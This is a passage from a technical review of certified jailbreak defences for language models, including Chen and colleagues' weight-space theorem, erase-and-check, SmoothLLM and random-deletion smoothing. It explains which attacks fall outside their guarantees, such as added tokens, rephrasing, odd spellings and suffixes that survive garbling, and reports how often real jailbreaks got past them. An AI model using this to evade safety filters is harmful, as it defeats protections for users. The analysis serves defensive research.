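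The tokens in the model's reply also pass through this table, because each one becomes part of the input for the next. Copying a column over "how" would therefore change the embedding of "how" in the reply, whereas changing the prompt would not. Some models use the same matrix in the output layer to help compute each token's probability, so a copied column also affects which words they generate. Qwen2.5-7B has separate input and output matrices, but the smallest models in its family use one matrix for both.

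A provider could avoid all these complications by drawing fresh noise for each position in the prompt instead of once for each column. The proof would then hold for any one-for-one swap. But this is ordinary randomized smoothing of the input, which Cohen and colleagues applied to images. The provider would have to measure p again with the new noise, and the guarantee would no longer depend on a basin in weight space.

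Requiring the model to answer with noise added is more realistic here than for open weights, because an attacker who can only write prompts cannot switch off noise that the provider adds.

Chen and colleagues are fairly open that this result is heuristic. They head the section "a heuristic analysis", state in the theorem that the lower bound "can be approximated" by the formula, and conclude in their limitations paragraph that "Theorem 4.5 serves as a geometric intuition regarding local stability". In the abstract, however, they make the much stronger claim that the theory guarantees robustness to changes in the input.

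### From harmful weights to harmful prompts

Chen and colleagues also argue in the opposite direction. If some change δ_W to the embedding matrix makes the model misbehave, they claim that a change δ_x to the input x can always do the same, because one can solve

Wδ_x = δ_W x

They justify this by calling W "column full-rank", which normally means that no column is a combination of the others. This is impossible for Qwen2.5-7B, whose table has about 150,000 columns of 3,584 numbers each, because at most 3,584 of those columns can be independent. The argument works only if W has full row rank, which means that combinations of its columns can produce any list of 3,584 numbers. They evidently mean this, since they also call the embedding layer "onto", the usual term for it.

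With the rank corrected, the equation has a solution, but it is usually a mixture, such as 0.3 of one token minus 0.2 of another plus small amounts of thousands more. A user can't type a mixture, because each position in the prompt has to be one of the 150,000 columns of the embedding table. Those columns are isolated points in a space of 3,584 dimensions, and the solution may not be near any of them. An attacker with open weights can skip the table and feed any numbers into the later layers, so the claim holds for that attacker. But a weakness in the weights does not necessarily give a user a harmful prompt.

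The argument also covers only changes to the embedding matrix. The damage from harmful fine-tuning may lie in later layers, and a change there need not correspond to any input.

Models that read images are closer to the continuous case, because a pixel can become slightly brighter or darker. Chen and colleagues found basins in three such models. The basins were widest for reading text in pictures and narrower for safety and harder visual reasoning. However, Theorem 4.5 covers only swapped tokens, so it does not apply to pixel changes.

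### Prompts outside the bound

Many jailbreak prompts add text to a request. An added token replaces nothing, so there is no old embedding to measure a distance from. Padding the original prompt with filler tokens would let each addition count as a swap, but a column can take only one new embedding, so 20 different added tokens would need 20 different fillers. At 1.7 each, their combined Euclidean distance would be 7.6, about 2,000 times the limit. Attacks that fill a long context with thousands of tokens exceed the limit by even more.

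Rephrasing a request changes most of its tokens and usually their number. Unusual spellings can have the same effect without any change in wording, because tokenizers split them into different pieces. Changing the capitalization of one letter may turn one token into three. Chen and colleagues exclude attacks that use random capitals or greatly change the number of tokens. In such cases, they write, "the resulting shift in the discrete token space will exceed the certified radius".

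They say that the bound mainly covers swaps between tokens of similar meaning, but such tokens can be much more than 0.0038 apart. *Bounded Reachability & Jailbreak Detection via Contraction-Constrained State Space Models* (2026) makes a related comparison, measuring how far words lie from their synonyms, their opposites and misspellings with one letter missing. In its toy classifier, the certified radius was well below the average distance between a word and its misspelling. The paper uses a different distance, the largest difference in any single entry, and offers the comparison only as a guide to orders of magnitude.

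Chen and colleagues conclude from their theory that larger models are more resistant to jailbreaking, but they do not test this against jailbreak prompts. One table shows noisy copies of Qwen2.5-7B refusing a prompt described in the caption as a jailbreak attempt, but the prompt is a plain harmful request from AdvBench.

### Flat regions where the model is wrong

Whether flatness in the weights protects against chosen inputs is an older question in image recognition, where inputs are close to continuous. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2026), in *When Flatness Does (Not) Guarantee Adversarial Robustness*, start from the same equivalence between input changes and weight changes but apply it near the network's output. The earlier layers turn an image into a list of m features φ. A last weight matrix w turns these features into scores for k classes, which become probabilities ŷ₁ to ŷ_k.

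They measure relative sharpness, which is the trace of the Hessian for these last weights multiplied by ‖w‖². For a single image and the usual training loss, they derive an exact formula:

κ = ‖w‖² · Σⱼ ŷⱼ(1 − ŷⱼ) · Σᵢ φᵢ²

A small κ means the loss is flat. The middle factor depends on how sure the network is. With two classes, the factor is 0.5 when both have a probability of 0.5, and about 0.02 when one has a probability of 0.99. The formula does not include the correct label, so a network that is sure of the wrong answer is as flat as one that is sure of the right answer.

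Walter and colleagues then bound the damage that a small change to the image can do. They assume that training has reached a minimum, that the features change at most L times as much as the image, and that the list of features has a length of at least r. Moving the image by at most δ then raises the loss by at most

(δ²L²/2r²) · κ + δ³kmL⁶/(24r³)

A flatter network makes the first term smaller but leaves the second one as it is. Even with κ = 0, the distance within which the formula keeps the rise in loss below ε is only

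δ = (r/L) · (24ε/(kmL³))^(1/3)

With 10 classes, 512 features and invented values of L = 10 and r = 1, the bound rules out a rise of 1 in the loss only up to a distance of about 0.0017. It shows that flatness at one image protects a neighbourhood of that image, but it guarantees nothing further away. Walter and colleagues do not offer it as a tight practical guarantee.

To test this, they multiplied the last weights of trained classifiers by a factor s, without retraining. A large s hardly affects which class scores highest but makes the network more confident. Although ‖w‖² grows as s², the factor for doubt shrinks exponentially, so the network gets flatter. For example, if two classes' scores differ by 5, multiplying the weights by 10 lowers κ by a factor of about 3 × 10¹⁷.

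One experiment used a weak attack that altered CIFAR-10 photographs in 25 tiny steps. Flatter versions of the network showed smaller rises in loss. In an example with s = 50, the loss stayed almost constant for many steps and then rose sharply. The width of this flat stretch varied from image to image and was too narrow to stop the network from changing its answer.

Walter and colleagues also followed a stronger attack that could change each pixel by up to 8 of 255 brightness levels. Sharpness rose to a peak and then fell to almost zero, while the loss remained high. The peak marks the boundary between two classes, where the network's confidence is lowest. Beyond it, confidence is high again, but in the wrong class. They call this flat region the "Uncanny Valley".

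Their experiments cover only image classifiers, and they note that their argument for focusing on the last layer fails for transformers because attention adds its own curvature. However, the formula for κ requires only a last weight matrix whose output is turned into probabilities, and language models choose their next token this way.

The strong bound can also help an attacker who uses a jailbreak prompt. Suppose that 99% of a model's noisy copies comply with the prompt. After a displacement of 0.003 at σ = 0.003, the share of safe answers can be at most Φ(−2.33 + 1), or about 9%. Compliance would then be as stable as refusal is on an ordinary harmful request. A noise test on AdvBench can't reveal this, because AdvBench contains only the plain requests.

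In their reply, Chen and colleagues accept the distinction between local and global robustness. They argue that an adversarial attack searches the whole landscape for a failure, while fine-tuning a large model hardly moves the weights, so for fine-tuning "local robustness effectively functions as global robustness". This depends on their untested expectation about larger models. They concede that the distinction matters for jailbreak prompts, since an attacker who can search anywhere does not have to stay in a protected neighbourhood.

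### Guarantees in words and characters

Other researchers have stated guarantees in terms of tokens, which a prompt writer can change directly. *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2023) proposes erase-and-check, which uses a safety filter, a separate program or model that labels a prompt harmful or safe. The procedure deletes the last token of the prompt and runs the filter on the remainder, then deletes the last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels the full prompt or any remainder harmful.

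If an attacker has added at most d tokens to the end of a harmful request, one of the remainders that erase-and-check tests is the original request. Erase-and-check therefore catches the altered request whenever the filter catches the original. This guarantee doesn't depend on noise or distance, and it holds for any added tokens. The certified detection rate is the share of unaltered harmful requests that the filter catches. On AdvBench, the rate was 92% with Llama 2 as the filter and 100% with DistilBERT, a much smaller model that Kumar and colleagues trained for the task. DistilBERT's training data included AdvBench requests, so it may do worse on harmful requests in another style.

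The procedure can also handle text added elsewhere in the prompt, but the number of checks grows quickly. These approximate counts are for a received prompt of 100 tokens, calculated from the growth rates Kumar and colleagues give.

| Where the attacker adds tokens | Most tokens per block, or in total if scattered | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 20 | 21 |
| In one block anywhere | 20 | 2,000 |
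| In two blocks anywhere | 20 | 4 million |
| Scattered | 3 | 167,000 |
| Scattered | 20 | more than 10²⁰ |

More checks also mean more chances of a false alarm. A harmless question about how to kill a frozen computer process might look harmful once its last words are gone. The Llama 2 version still labelled 97% of safe prompts correctly with up to 20 tokens erased from the end.

Erase-and-check works well for added text because it flags a prompt if any one of its shortened versions looks harmful, whereas smoothing takes an average or a vote. Kumar and colleagues do not try to stop an attacker from making a safe prompt look harmful, since nobody gains much from that. But the guarantee requires the original request to appear word for word in the longer prompt. If the attacker rephrases it or replaces one of its words, no shortened version matches the original. Theorem 4.5 has the opposite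 limitation, as it allows swaps but no additions.

Instead of erasing text, *SmoothLLM* (2023) garbles it. The defence makes N copies of a prompt, changes a random share of the characters in each, and takes a majority vote over the model's responses. If each copy independently gets a safe response with probability α, the chance that at least half of them do is

Σ C(N, t) αᵗ(1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵗ, summed over t from N/2 (rounded up) to N

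where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With ten copies, an α of 0.8 gives a 99.4% chance of a safe outcome, but an α of 0.3 gives only 15%. Voting helps only if most garbled copies are already safe.

The calculation of α assumes that the attack is an added suffix that is "k-unstable", meaning that it fails once at least k of its characters change. Suppose that a prompt has 200 characters, half of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 20 characters at random. More than 99% of the copies are safe if five changes to the suffix break the attack, but only about 2% are if it takes 15. The formal statement in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) requires k to be no larger than the number of changed characters, so the certificate doesn't cover an attack that survives all 20 changes. The defender doesn't know k, because the attacker chooses the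 suffix.

According to *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), real attacks rarely have such a threshold. In its tests of two known types of automated attack, the success rate fell exponentially as more characters changed, without dropping suddenly to zero. The paper therefore assumes only that an attack fails with probability at least 1 − ε after k changes. With ε = 0.2 and k = 5 in the example above, α is still about 0.8 and the vote of ten still gives about 99%. This assumption is more believable, but k and ε are now measured on known attacks, and a new attack may have different values.

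A certificate based on random deletion does not depend on how fragile the attack is. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) uses one from Huang and colleagues for text classifiers, which covers insertions, deletions and substitutions together. Suppose the method deletes each token with probability q before classifying the text. If an attacker substitutes r tokens, all of them disappear with probability qʳ, and what is left is then the same as if nobody had changed the text. The smoothed probability p of the right label can therefore fall by at most 1 − qʳ:

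new probability ≥ p − 1 + qʳ

With p = 0.99 and q = 0.95, this keeps the probability above 0.5 for up to 13 edits, but the classifier receives only about five tokens out of every hundred. Covering 20 edits requires q to be about 0.967, which leaves about three. As with noisy embeddings, the guarantee depends on how well the model can classify a text from the few tokens that remain. A few words might be enough for a classifier to recognize a topic, but not for a chatbot to answer a detailed question.

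Two papers from 2026 try to apply this kind of smoothing to chatbots. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* removes tokens at random from the user's text and leaves the system prompt and the conversation's formatting intact. This preserves more of what the model needs, but it assumes the attack is confined to the user's text. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* gives a theoretical analysis of smoothing defences in general, and its method needs no access to the model's weights.

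*Breaking the Assumptions* (Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy, 2026) tested how often real jailbreak prompts meet the conditions of such guarantees. It checked six defences on six open-weight models with 14 to 35 billion weights, using 100 jailbreak prompts from more than 40 public sources. The prompts were fluent text whose harmful intent lay in the meaning of the whole request, so there was no separate piece to erase.

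The attacks succeeded equally often no matter how many tokens erase-and-check erased. Garbling characters, as SmoothLLM does, raised the success rate in one of Pratap and colleagues' case studies. A filter that looks for improbable strings of text detected nothing in 3,000 trials. The researchers assembled a fourth defence from a published framework and a standard statistical rule. It monitors a conversation for signs of growing harm, and it missed 87.9% of the successful jailbreaks.

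None of this contradicts the theorems, since the prompts did not meet their conditions. The test was also fairly mild, because the prompts were already public and nobody had adapted them to a particular defence. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that attacks by someone with full access to the model and the defence set an upper limit on worst-case robustness. Such attacks could only have made the results of Pratap and colleagues worse. Among attacks of the same kind, they found that the choice of model mattered more for safety than the choice of defence.
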